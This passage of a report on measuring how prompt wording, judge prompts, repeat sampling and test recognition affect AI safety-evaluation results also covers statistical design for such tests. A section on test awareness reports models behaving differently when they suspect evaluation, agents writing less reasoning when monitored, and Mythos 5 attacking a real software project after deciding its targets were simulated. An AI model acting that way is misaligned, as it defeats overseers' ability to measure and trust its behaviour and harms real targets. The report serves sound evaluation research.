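Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench and seems to account for most of the overall swing. The category figures appear to average over the six models. If they do, the swing on the other 300 requests was at most about 3.5 points on average, though it may have been larger for individual models. This estimate is rough because Zhang's figures are not fully consistent. For example, the appendix gives GLM-5 an overall swing of 6.4 points, while the main results give 18.6.

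Zhang's explanation for the copyright result is that people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The shared definition of harm may also have contributed. It counts a response as harmful if it contains information that would enable the harm, but reproducing a protected text is itself the harm. A judge has to interpret the definition loosely to cover such a case, and small differences in wording could affect how loosely. The zero for harassment is less informative than it looks, because the judge flagged no responses in that category under any prompt. The models may have refused every request.

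Without human labels, there's no way to know which of the 12 prompts is right. DeepSeek V3's true failure rate on these responses could be near 13%, near 38% or somewhere else. Zhang concludes that such benchmarks are under-specified, which is a weaker claim than calling them inaccurate. The judge also labelled each response only once per prompt, so the swings may partly reflect variation between repeat runs of the same prompt.

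A supplementary experiment with three judge models doesn't separate the effect of the judge from that of its instructions. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of responses, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 used only the third version of each prompt, which had produced the highest rates for five of the six models when Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, so its higher rate may come from stricter instructions rather than a stricter judge.

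### When a model judge makes results steadier

On capability tests, using a language model as the judge can remove most of the apparent effect of wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question. They scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method applies a fixed rule, such as searching the response for an answer in the expected format or checking which option the model assigns the highest probability. The other method gives a language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asks it whether the response matches the correct answer.

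The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the fixed rule, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Gemma-2 had evidently given correct answers in forms that the rule didn't recognise. The rankings of the four open-weight models under different templates also became much more consistent, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

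A fixed rule can be adequate for scoring answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct answer. Scores were about as steady as with a model judge. Any scoring method, whether a rule or a model, needs to accept correct answers in unexpected forms.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording may be mostly an artifact of scoring. They count Sclar and colleagues' experiment on prompt layouts among the studies that attributed this sensitivity to the model, and scoring may indeed explain some of the gaps it found. But Hua and colleagues' own human check supports a weaker conclusion. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was right depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond,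 a set of very difficult science questions. As with the harmful requests in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the average stayed steady even though many individual results changed.

A model judge removed a swing in Hua and colleagues' study and created one in Zhang's, but the two studies varied different things. Hua and colleagues changed the prompt for the model under test and kept the judge's task the same, while Zhang kept the responses the same and changed the judge's prompt. The judges' tasks also differed. Hua and colleagues' judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer meant the same thing. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama-3.1's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge moved only from 82.6% to 82.8%. Zhang's safety judge had no correct answer to compare with and had to apply a definition of harm.

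Zhang's category results fit this explanation, since the large swing occurred in the category where the definition is hardest to apply. This suggests that a model judge should give fairly steady labels when the safe choice is clear, but that the judge prompt can affect the labels more than the tested model's behaviour does when it is unclear. This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which changed both prompts at once.

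### Running the same prompt again

Even a perfect judge would record some changes between wordings, because a model's output depends partly on chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this effect in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. Each model received 876 harmful prompts at each of four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words). Judges labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or compliance.

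Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 runs. This was more common at higher temperatures. With five seeds at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature one. A single run agreed with the result of repeated sampling 92.4% of the time when Larsen pooled all temperatures, and 94.2% to 97.7% at a fixed temperature. For the pooled data, agreement exceeded 97% only with at least three runs.

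These agreement rates sound high, but comparing two wordings requires two runs, and either of them could be the unusual one. If a single run matches the usual label with probability q, two runs of an identical prompt will differ with a probability of roughly

$$2q(1 - q)$$

At a fixed temperature, this gives about 4% to 11%. That range is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because the unstable responses cluster on a minority of prompts. Still, a researcher who ran each wording once could find that a tenth of the labels had changed even though the rewording had no effect. Zhou and colleagues repeated identical prompts and found no flips from safe to unsafe for two models. Without those repeats, their result would be hard to interpret.

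Larsen's figures reflect the judge as well as chance in the model. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts received more than one label. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same responses, 27.3% did. The two judges agreed on 89% of labels overall and most often disagreed over whether a response was a refusal or partial help. A response near that line can change label when the model words its refusal slightly differently. Three labels therefore produce more flips than the two used by Zhou and colleagues, safe and unsafe, which probably explains some of the gap between their zero and Larsen's 5% to 12% at the same temperature.

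Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of those about copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs shared a label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Zhang's judge was also least consistent on copyright. A vague boundary seems to affect both the model and the judge, so a test of copyright requests is exposed to error from both.

At temperature zero a model always picks the most probable next word, so the seed should make no difference. Larsen suggests that the remaining flips come from rounding in the processors that run the model. Rounding can vary with batching, where a server processes several users' requests together to save time, because batching can change the order of the calculations. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then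 builds on that word.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether batching requests affects refusals. In three very small models, scoring errors made refusals look more fragile than they were. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for labels on capability questions. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were refusals in new words that the automatic scorer had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

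The apparent fragility of refusals wasn't confirmed either. Across 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as capability labels, and more changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases from the first experiment. The standard software reproduced 22 of the changes, while a version whose calculations don't depend on the batch reproduced none. This is good evidence that rounding caused them.

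Batching therefore does affect results, but far too little to explain the swings in the wording experiments, at least in models like these. Only one person reviewed the 63 cases, so the exact rate is uncertain. Kadadekar also found that nearly three quarters of the apparent flips came from the scorer, which matters more for tests of wording. When real changes are rare, even a scorer with a low error rate can produce most of the changes a test records.

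### A scenario the model may have met before

Neither the judge nor chance explains the large swings in the insider-trading experiment. They may have occurred because the models had seen the published scenario in training. To examine this, the same team ran a follow-up with 200 new versions of the scenario, 50 in each of four groups: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. They ran every version, and the original, 100 times on each model.

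The models fell into four groups. Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. Llama 2 traded on it more often as the prompt approached the original's length and continued to do so in much longer versions, but the original didn't stand out from others of its length. Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 and two Mistral models failed most often on the original and versions of similar length, and less often on much shorter or longer ones. Failure rates differed most sharply between versions for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Qwen 3's rate rose from 0% on the much shorter versions to about 30% on the slightly shorter ones. Llama 3.3's was about 1% on shorter versions and over 85% on the original.

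The researchers infer that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 know the rule against insider trading, since they usually follow it in other versions of the scenario, but that the published text has created a blind spot. If so, their failure rates on the original are a poor guide to how they'd behave elsewhere. Such a blind spot would be surprising, because a developer who trained a model on a known test scenario would presumably teach it the right answer. The scenario's creators had also attached a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training data.

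The results show that the scenario's length and form matter a great deal, but the evidence that training caused this is weak. The failure rate also rose for new versions of about the original's length, which the models can't have memorised. A much shorter version may change more than the wording, because it may leave out detail that creates the pressure to trade. In the earlier experiment, Llama 3.3 also failed more often when the firm was renamed Phoenix Asset Management than on the original, which is hard to explain if the model was reacting specially to the exact text. A useful control would have been to test the same set of lengths on an unpublished scenario. If its original version stood out in the same way, prior exposure couldn't be the reason.

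### Noticing that it is a test

A model can also recognise a test that it has never seen. Invented companies, conveniently placed temptations and tools that don't quite work are all clues, and rewriting the test can add or remove them. More capable models are getting better at noticing. AISI has reported that every model in one of its studies could reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real deployment data when asked. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described further tests on models before their release. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

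A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices safer or less safe, or by how much.

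A small experiment suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice kept the task the same but added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%, so the earlier model's results would not have suggested such a large drop in Fable 5.2. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, chosen because the model cheated there. The line may also have reminded the model to behave well, whether or not it had already guessed that it was being tested.

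Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave more safely. When Järviniemi and colleagues investigated Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, they found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Believing that nobody could be hurt may have made the attack seem acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model says it thinks the situation is a simulation. When a model suspects a test, its measured failure rate may be too low if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, or too high if it thinks its actions have no consequences.

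This makes a low and stable failure rate harder to interpret. Let r be the share of runs in which a model treats the situation as a test, f_T its failure rate in those runs and f_N its failure rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$m = r f_T + (1 - r) f_N$$

Suppose that r is 96% and that the model never fails when it thinks it is in a test. A measured failure rate of 2% would then mean that it fails half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and only about 12 of 300 runs would show how it behaves in that case. A low average can therefore hide a high failure rate in unsuspected tests if r is high. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 isn't a measurement of r, since the model may often have considered the possibility of a test and then dismissed or ignored it.

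Rewording the prompts wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. If every version keeps the clues that let the model recognise the test, r stays high and the failure rate stays low, so the result looks robust. If some versions remove a clue, the failure rate may rise, and a researcher could mistake the effect of recognition for an effect of wording. The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which has happened, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

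Claude Sonnet 4 had a perfect record on insider trading across more than 200 versions of the scenario. It may have learned the rule, or it may have recognised the plot every time. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every version has the same failing firm and the same illegal tip. For Sonnet 4, having learned the rule is at least as plausible, since the trade is plainly illegal and models of its generation seem to react less to signs of a test. For a model like Mythos 5.2, the same record would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

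## How does one design and analyse a test of sensitivity to wording?

To show that wording changes what a model does, a researcher has to rule out other explanations for a difference in results, such as the judge, chance, and clues that reveal the test. Most of this has to be planned before the first run. For example, if the researcher runs the original prompt only once, later analysis can't show how often its label would have changed with the same wording.

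### What to estimate

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) boils a safety evaluation down to whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. When each request has several wordings, there are several ways to combine those verdicts. Suppose that a model receives four harmful requests in three wordings each:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | unsafe | safe | safe |
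| Request B | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Request C | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Request D | safe | safe | safe |

Three of the 12 responses are unsafe, so the average failure rate is 25%. The failure rate for the worst wording is 50%, and 75% of the requests fail under at least one wording.

An organisation choosing a model for its staff needs the average failure rate across wordings, because staff will phrase their requests in many ways. A developer about to build one fixed prompt into a product needs the failure rate for the worst wording, which shows how badly an unlucky choice could turn out. For decisions about misuse, the most useful figure is the share of requests that fail under at least one wording, because someone seeking forbidden instructions can keep rephrasing until one attempt works.

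The researcher should make this choice before seeing the results. Otherwise a company could report 25% and its critics 75% from the same 12 responses.

### Choosing and checking the wordings

An average over wordings is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which wordings it covers. These might be all the messages a nurse could plausibly type to ask a particular question, or all the sets of instructions that keep a test's facts and rules. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who use language models as judges, treats this choice as a substantive decision rather than a technical detail. Results look less stable than they are when paraphrases alter the task, and more stable than they are when paraphrases are nearly identical.

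Researchers disagree about which prompt changes count as changes of wording. Kishore would vary the order of the instructions, the role that the prompt assigns and the output format. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, would hold the answer format constant, along with the task, the test content, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) includes more kinds of change than either, treating a basic prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates document retrieval as samples from one population. Messing would make step-by-step reasoning a separate factor in the design.

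Messing's stricter rule seems better for safety tests. Hua and colleagues showed experimentally that a fixed scoring rule can mark a correct answer wrong because its format is unexpected. Assigning the model a role is a framing change that could affect how willing the model is to help.

Real users' messages are the best source of wordings where privacy rules allow their use. Failing that, several people and several programs should write the variants independently, because variants from one source share its habits. Let ρ be the correlation between how far any two variants' failure rates fall from the population's average. Then W variants carry only as much information as

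$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten variants are worth fewer than two. This is a real concern for Zhou and colleagues' five forms, three of which came from the same translation software, though nobody has measured ρ for them.

The researcher then needs to check that each variant keeps the original's meaning. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm this before anyone collects data. The experts shouldn't know which version is the original. If they check after the runs, they also shouldn't know which variants produced failures, because they might be tempted to reject those variants as changes of meaning. In a safety test, the experts need to decide whether an informed person would judge the same action differently in the two versions.

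A few decoys help show whether the experts are paying attention. In the insider-trading scenario, for example, a decoy could drop the detail that the merger is unannounced, which would make the trade legal. An expert who passes that version as equivalent will probably miss subtler changes too. The researcher should report results for all the variants and, separately, for those that both experts accepted. If an effect appears only in the full set, changes of meaning probably caused it.

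### Controls

The basic control is to run the original prompt as many times as there are wordings. A study that tries each request in five wordings, for example, needs to compare them with five runs of the original prompt. Both sets then give the model five chances to fail, so any extra failures in the reworded set come from the wording. Zhou and colleagues ran this control for two of their five models, and Kim's study of requests with tools still lacks it.

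Adding a sentence to a prompt changes its length as well as its content. Comparing it with a neutral sentence of the same length separates the two effects. To test the effect of "I'm due on stage in five minutes", a researcher could also test a version that says "I'm sitting at my desk this afternoon". If both additions raise the failure rate equally, urgency isn't the cause.

A test of sensitivity to wording should include harmless requests, each matched to a harmful one in topic and vocabulary. For example, a request for a fake bank message designed to steal passwords could be paired with a request for a genuine bank message about password security. If a rewording makes the model refuse the harmful request, its response to the harmless one shows whether it has become better at telling the two apart or just more cautious, in which case it refuses both.

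Every model should receive the same text, prepared in advance, and the original prompts and their variants should be run in random order over the same period. Companies sometimes update a model without notice, so if all the original prompts run on Monday and all the variants on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of wording. Kishore therefore advises researchers to record the model's version and the date of access and to keep the raw output.

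Keeping the raw output also makes it possible to study the judge separately. The researcher holds the responses fixed and has several judges label them again under several sets of instructions. Messing did this with 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judge models labelled every response under five versions of the instructions, eight times each. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty in the average safety rating:

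| Source of uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|
| Which judge did the labelling | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| New wordings affecting some judges differently from others | 12.4% |
| New wordings affecting all judges alike | under 0.5% |

Rewording the instructions apparently shifted the three judges in different directions, so the shifts largely cancelled out. Shifts can't cancel out this way in a study with a single judge, which may be why Zhang found large swings from rewording alone. Messing's sample had only 36 different prompts, and 94% of the ratings were "safe", so the disagreements come from a few borderline responses.

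### The variance formula

Messing's table is based on generalizability theory, which came out of educational and psychological testing, where a pupil's mark may depend on the examiner, the question and the day. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972. The researcher first runs a pilot study to estimate how much variance each source contributes, then uses those estimates to predict how precise a larger study would be.

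Suppose that N items all appear in the same W wordings, such as a polite version, an indirect version and a translation, and that the model runs R times on each combination. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Messing's formula, without its terms for judges and temperature, gives the variance of the average failure rate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{I}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{W}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IW}}{NW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{R}}{NWR}$$

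- σ²_I is the variance between items. Some requests are more likely than others to draw unsafe help, whatever the wording.
- σ²_W is the variance between wordings, averaged over the items. It is large if, say, the indirect version raises the failure rate across the board.
- σ²_IW is the interaction between items and wordings. It is large if a wording makes some requests unsafe and others safe, so that the changes cancel out in the average.
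- σ²_R is the variance between identical runs.

The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the true one. An invented benchmark with an average failure rate of about 26% shows how the terms behave. Let the standard deviations be 30 percentage points between items, 3 between wordings, 20 for the interaction and 25 between runs:

| Items | Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
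|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.4 |

Repeating one wording ten times barely reduces the standard error. Even with 2,000 items, the error stays at 3 points or more, because only new wordings reduce the part that comes from wording. A researcher who ignored that part would calculate a standard error of about 1 point for the same 2,000 items and be far too confident. In Messing's simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of items grew.

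The formula changes if each item has its own separate paraphrases. The wording and interaction terms then merge into a single term divided by N × W, which becomes negligible when there are many items.

### A worked example for one scenario

With a single scenario there are no other items to average over, so wording matters far more. Take a scenario with an average failure rate of 40% and a standard deviation of 20 points between wordings. A researcher runs one wording 300 times and gets 40%. The usual formula for the standard error is

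$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{300}} = 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. That is a fair description of how well the researcher knows the failure rate for that particular wording. As an estimate of the average over all wordings, though, it is out by a factor of seven, because the wording itself was a single draw from a population that varies by 20 points.

The correct calculation adds the two sources of error. The chance variance of a single run, averaged over wordings, is 0.40 − 0.40² − 0.20², or 0.20. With W wordings and 300 runs in total, the standard error is therefore

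$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{W} + \frac{0.20}{300}}$$

| Wordings | Runs of each | Error from wording | Error from chance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 20.0 | 2.6 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 16 | about 19 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

All four designs use the same number of runs. The usual figure of 2.8 points is right only if every run has a new wording. Using 16 wordings reduces the wording component to 5 points, and halving it again would take 64 wordings.

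These figures hold only if the wordings are independent. If ten variants came from one translation tool and had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 15 points instead of 6.8, and the researcher could not tell this from the data.

They also assume the researcher knows the 20-point standard deviation, which has to come from a pilot study. If the wordings' failure rates follow a bell curve, an estimate of 20 points from ten wordings is compatible with a true value from about 14 to 37. With fewer wordings, the range is much wider. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between four prompts is 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked paraphrases, which seems a reasonable minimum for a pilot.

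Kishore's example also shows that a judge's scores can be consistent across repeats and still depend on the choice of prompt and judge. In simulated data, three model judges rate 120 written requests to a professor for appropriateness, using four versions of the instructions, five times each. When the same judge repeats the same instructions, its scores agree closely, with a median of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. But only 74% of the variance in a single call's scores, after setting aside differences in overall strictness, reflects differences between requests that would hold up with another prompt or judge. Four more runs with the same prompt and judge raise this to 78%, while four calls spread over two prompts and two judges raise it to 88%. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't measure any real model.

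Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, however. Kishore deliberately made the simulated judges score longer answers higher than the simulated human raters did. Because the judges shared this bias, the variance analysis counted it as part of the genuine differences between answers, and the usual measures of agreement with the human scores didn't reveal it either. It showed up only when Kishore checked whether the judges' scores rose relative to the human scores as answers got longer.

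### Testing the differences

Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Several standard methods suit a study of wording, but each can give misleading results.

**Paired tests.** Each request appears in both wordings, so the simplest suitable test is McNemar's, which uses only the requests whose label changed. If a rewording has no overall effect, changes from safe to unsafe should be about as common as changes from unsafe to safe. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Zhou and colleagues' indirect form changed about 17 requests from safe to unsafe and about 45 from unsafe to safe. If the rewording had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 studies.

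McNemar's test checks only whether the average changed, so it misses changes that cancel out. To learn whether wording affects individual requests, a researcher should compare how many labels change between wordings with how many change between repeated runs of the same wording. McNemar's test is also weak when few labels change. Even if all the changes go in the same direction, at least six labels have to change before the result can reach the usual 5% threshold.

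**Correction for multiple comparisons.** Five models and four rewordings make 20 comparisons. Even if wording had no effect, on average one of them would pass the 5% threshold, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. To correct for this, Holm's method sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20 (0.0025), the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one misses its threshold.

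Stricter significance thresholds make real effects easier to miss, and in a safety test, missing a new weakness is often worse than raising a false alarm. Researchers should therefore publish the size of each difference with its confidence interval. If a rewording raised the failure rate by 6 percentage points, with an interval from −1 to 13, the result isn't significant, but researchers shouldn't treat the rewording as harmless.

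**Bootstrapping by item** puts a confidence interval around almost any statistic. A program draws a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing duplicates, recalculates the statistic and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program has to draw whole items, with all their wordings and repeats. If it drew single responses, it would treat five answers to one request as answers to five unrelated requests, and the interval would be too narrow. Broadwater (2026) resampled whole prompts this way in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*.

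Such an interval describes how results might vary with new items in the same wordings. It doesn't account for untried wordings, and it is a particularly poor guide to the worst case because no resample can include a wording worse than the worst one in the data.

**Mixed-effects logistic models.** When a study has several kinds of rewording, a single model can estimate all their effects together. Let p_iw be the probability that item i fails in wording w, and let x_w be 1 if the wording is urgent and 0 if it isn't. Then

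$$\log\frac{p_{iw}}{1 - p_{iw}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_w + u_i + v_w + z_{iw}$$

Here β₀ sets the baseline and β₁ is the effect of urgency. The other terms are random: u_i is the item's tendency to fail, v_w is the effect of the particular sentence and z_iw is the effect of that sentence on that item. A researcher who expresses urgency in only one sentence can't separate β₁ from v_w, so a study needs several urgent sentences to support a claim about urgency in general.

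These models usually assume that the items' tendencies follow a bell curve, but safety failures often cluster in a few requests, as Heverin's did, while most requests never produce one. If a model never fails under some wording, the estimated effect of that wording can diverge towards minus infinity. The results also depend on the scale used. When Messing analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty with percentages and 6.1% with log odds. According to Messing, the US standards agency NIST has developed a model of this kind in its publication AI 800-3, which also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions.

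**Rank correlation**, such as Kendall's tau, measures how well the order of the models holds across wordings. That is enough for a buyer who only wants the safest model, and who may not mind if a rewording raises every model's failure rate by 10 points. But a regulator who has set a maximum failure rate would need to know about that rise, which Kendall's tau would not show. Switching between Zhang's judge prompts largely preserved the order of six models but changed one model's failure rate by 24 points.

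With few models, tau is also easy to overrate. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings will match exactly about 4% of the time. Models with nearly equal scores may swap places by chance, so the tau between two wordings needs to be compared with the tau between two runs of the same wording.

### Averages or worst cases

Some researchers would report the average result over wordings, and others think safety tests should look for the worst result. The argument for the worst case is that safe responses don't undo a harmful one. A model that refuses 99 versions of a request for a weapon design and answers the hundredth has still given away the design. An attacker will look for that version, and if a product has millions of users, one of them may write it by accident.

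The main argument for averages is that the worst case depends on how many wordings researchers try. A laboratory that tries 50 will usually find a worse result than one that tries five, and so report the same model as less safe. With enough effort, testers can probably find some wording that defeats most models, and the result then depends more on how long they searched than on how safe the model is.

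Chance also exaggerates the worst case. Suppose ten wordings all have a true failure rate of 40% and each is run 30 times. By luck alone, the highest observed rate will on average be about 27 points above the lowest, which a reader could easily mistake for a real effect of wording. To avoid this, a tester can use one set of runs to find the worst wording and a fresh set to measure its failure rate.

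A limit on the number of attempts meets much of the objection about patience. Ulurmak and Kurban call for safety results at attempt budgets that the researcher fixes in advance. If a request fails in f of W wordings, the chance that a user who tries k of them at random gets at least one unsafe response is

$$P_k = 1 - \binom{W - f}{k} \Big/ \binom{W}{k}$$

If a request fails in two of ten wordings and each attempt uses a different wording, the chance of at least one failure is 20% for one attempt, 53% for three and 78% for five. Averaging over requests gives a curve that starts at the ordinary failure rate, for one attempt, and rises to the share of requests that fail in at least one wording. Two laboratories can compare their curves at the same number of attempts if they use similar wordings.

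The curve still understates the danger from a skilled attacker, who learns from each refusal rather than picking wordings at random. Measuring that risk requires people or programs that adapt their attacks as they go, not just a fixed set of paraphrases. For ordinary use, the average is the better summary, as long as it is reported with the results for individual requests.

### Many wordings or many repeats

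Researchers studying capabilities were the first to argue for testing with many prompts. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues argued that researchers should score models on a varied set of prompts instead of one, and should choose the summary statistic to suit the user. PromptEval, a method from the same year, reduces the testing needed by running only some of the combinations of question and prompt. It then fits a statistical model to the results and estimates the spread of scores over all the prompts. Estimating the missing results from general patterns works well for averages but is less suited to finding the one combination that unexpectedly fails.

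Broadwater takes the opposite approach and repeats the same prompts many times. The idea comes from engineering, where manufacturers expose a component to heat or vibration until its weak points show. Broadwater first ran about 90 prompts in 18 risk categories three times each on four models, including GPT-4o. Average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero. All four models failed in some runs, and each had fewer prompts with a perfect record than in the three-run test.

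That drop is partly automatic, because more runs give each prompt more chances to fail. A prompt with a true failure rate of 2% has a 94% chance of passing all 3 runs but only a 13% chance of passing all 100. Three runs of each prompt would already give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but the extra runs show which prompts fail and how often.

Broadwater found that the estimates stabilised after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That may be too few runs to detect rare failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing all 50 runs, and seeing no failures in 50 runs is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

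The gap between the models depended on what counted as a failure. Google's Gemma 3N gave harmful responses in 5.4% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 1.3%, a ratio of about four. When Broadwater also counted failures to refuse, the ratio rose to 11. With gibberish included, it fell to 2.5, because GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in 6% of runs.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to predict how many failures a company will see. At 5.4%, 100,000 queries would produce about 5,400 harmful responses. This forecast holds if a product's prompts resemble the test's and occur in the same proportions. It suits software that fills in a fixed template, such as a program that summarises every incoming complaint with the same instructions. When people write their own requests, the forecast also depends on wording, which the reported experiments didn't vary.

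If each request can be run 100 times, a company that has already fixed its template should use that template for all 100 runs. For a chatbot that the public will use, 100 wordings run once each would give the most precise average. Twenty wordings run five times each would be nearly as precise in many cases, and would also give some idea of which wordings cause trouble.

### What official guidance asks for

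Official guidance covers how to tune and disclose prompts better than how to sample them. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, appeared in July 2026. Ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, developed it. It builds on AI 800-2, a NIST draft, and both call for tests that allow fair comparison, resemble real use and keep costs under control.

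The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should be the same for every model, but it allows different prompts for different models when the purpose is to find out what each can do. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on different items from those used for the final result. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. It asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

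The document recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, which matches the division between ordinary use and misuse. But it deals mainly with tests of capability and excludes tests of propensity and refusals, where sensitivity to wording is most relevant to safety. Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations cover propensity. Their definition of a safety evaluation includes both a well-meant question about the dose of a drug and a request for harmful instructions, so a test of wording based on it would need both kinds of request.

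*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series from the same network, AAIMES, warns more directly that the language and writing style of prompts can determine the result. Evaluators should disclose the prompts they gave the model and, if a model did the judging, the judge's version and prompt. They should also state whether a result describes a single attempt or users asking the same thing in hundreds of ways.

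The AAIMES Network wants almost every result to include a confidence interval, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. The interval shows how the score might change with a different set of 100 similar questions. If all 100 original questions used the same prompt template, a different template could move the score outside that interval.

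## Does a weakness found in one domain show up in others?

A model's failure rate in one domain is a poor guide to its rate in another. Model rankings carry over better, as long as both tests measure the same kind of behaviour. There is less evidence on whether the same stressors cause the most failures in every domain, because few researchers have tested several stressors in several domains and reported the results for each model.

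### Failure rates

Bugaud compared seven domains of harmful request, with 20 scenarios in each. Every scenario came in two versions. In one, the user asked the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, and in the other, the user asked for help committing it without getting caught. Five open-weight models answered each version three times, which gave 4,200 responses. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, scored the harmful guidance in each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of requests for help that drew a score of 3 or more:

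| Domain | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek R1 32B | Mistral Nemo 12B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 5 | 7 | 8 | 27 | 27 | 14.7 |
| Corruption | 7 | 15 | 10 | 38 | 38 | 21.7 |
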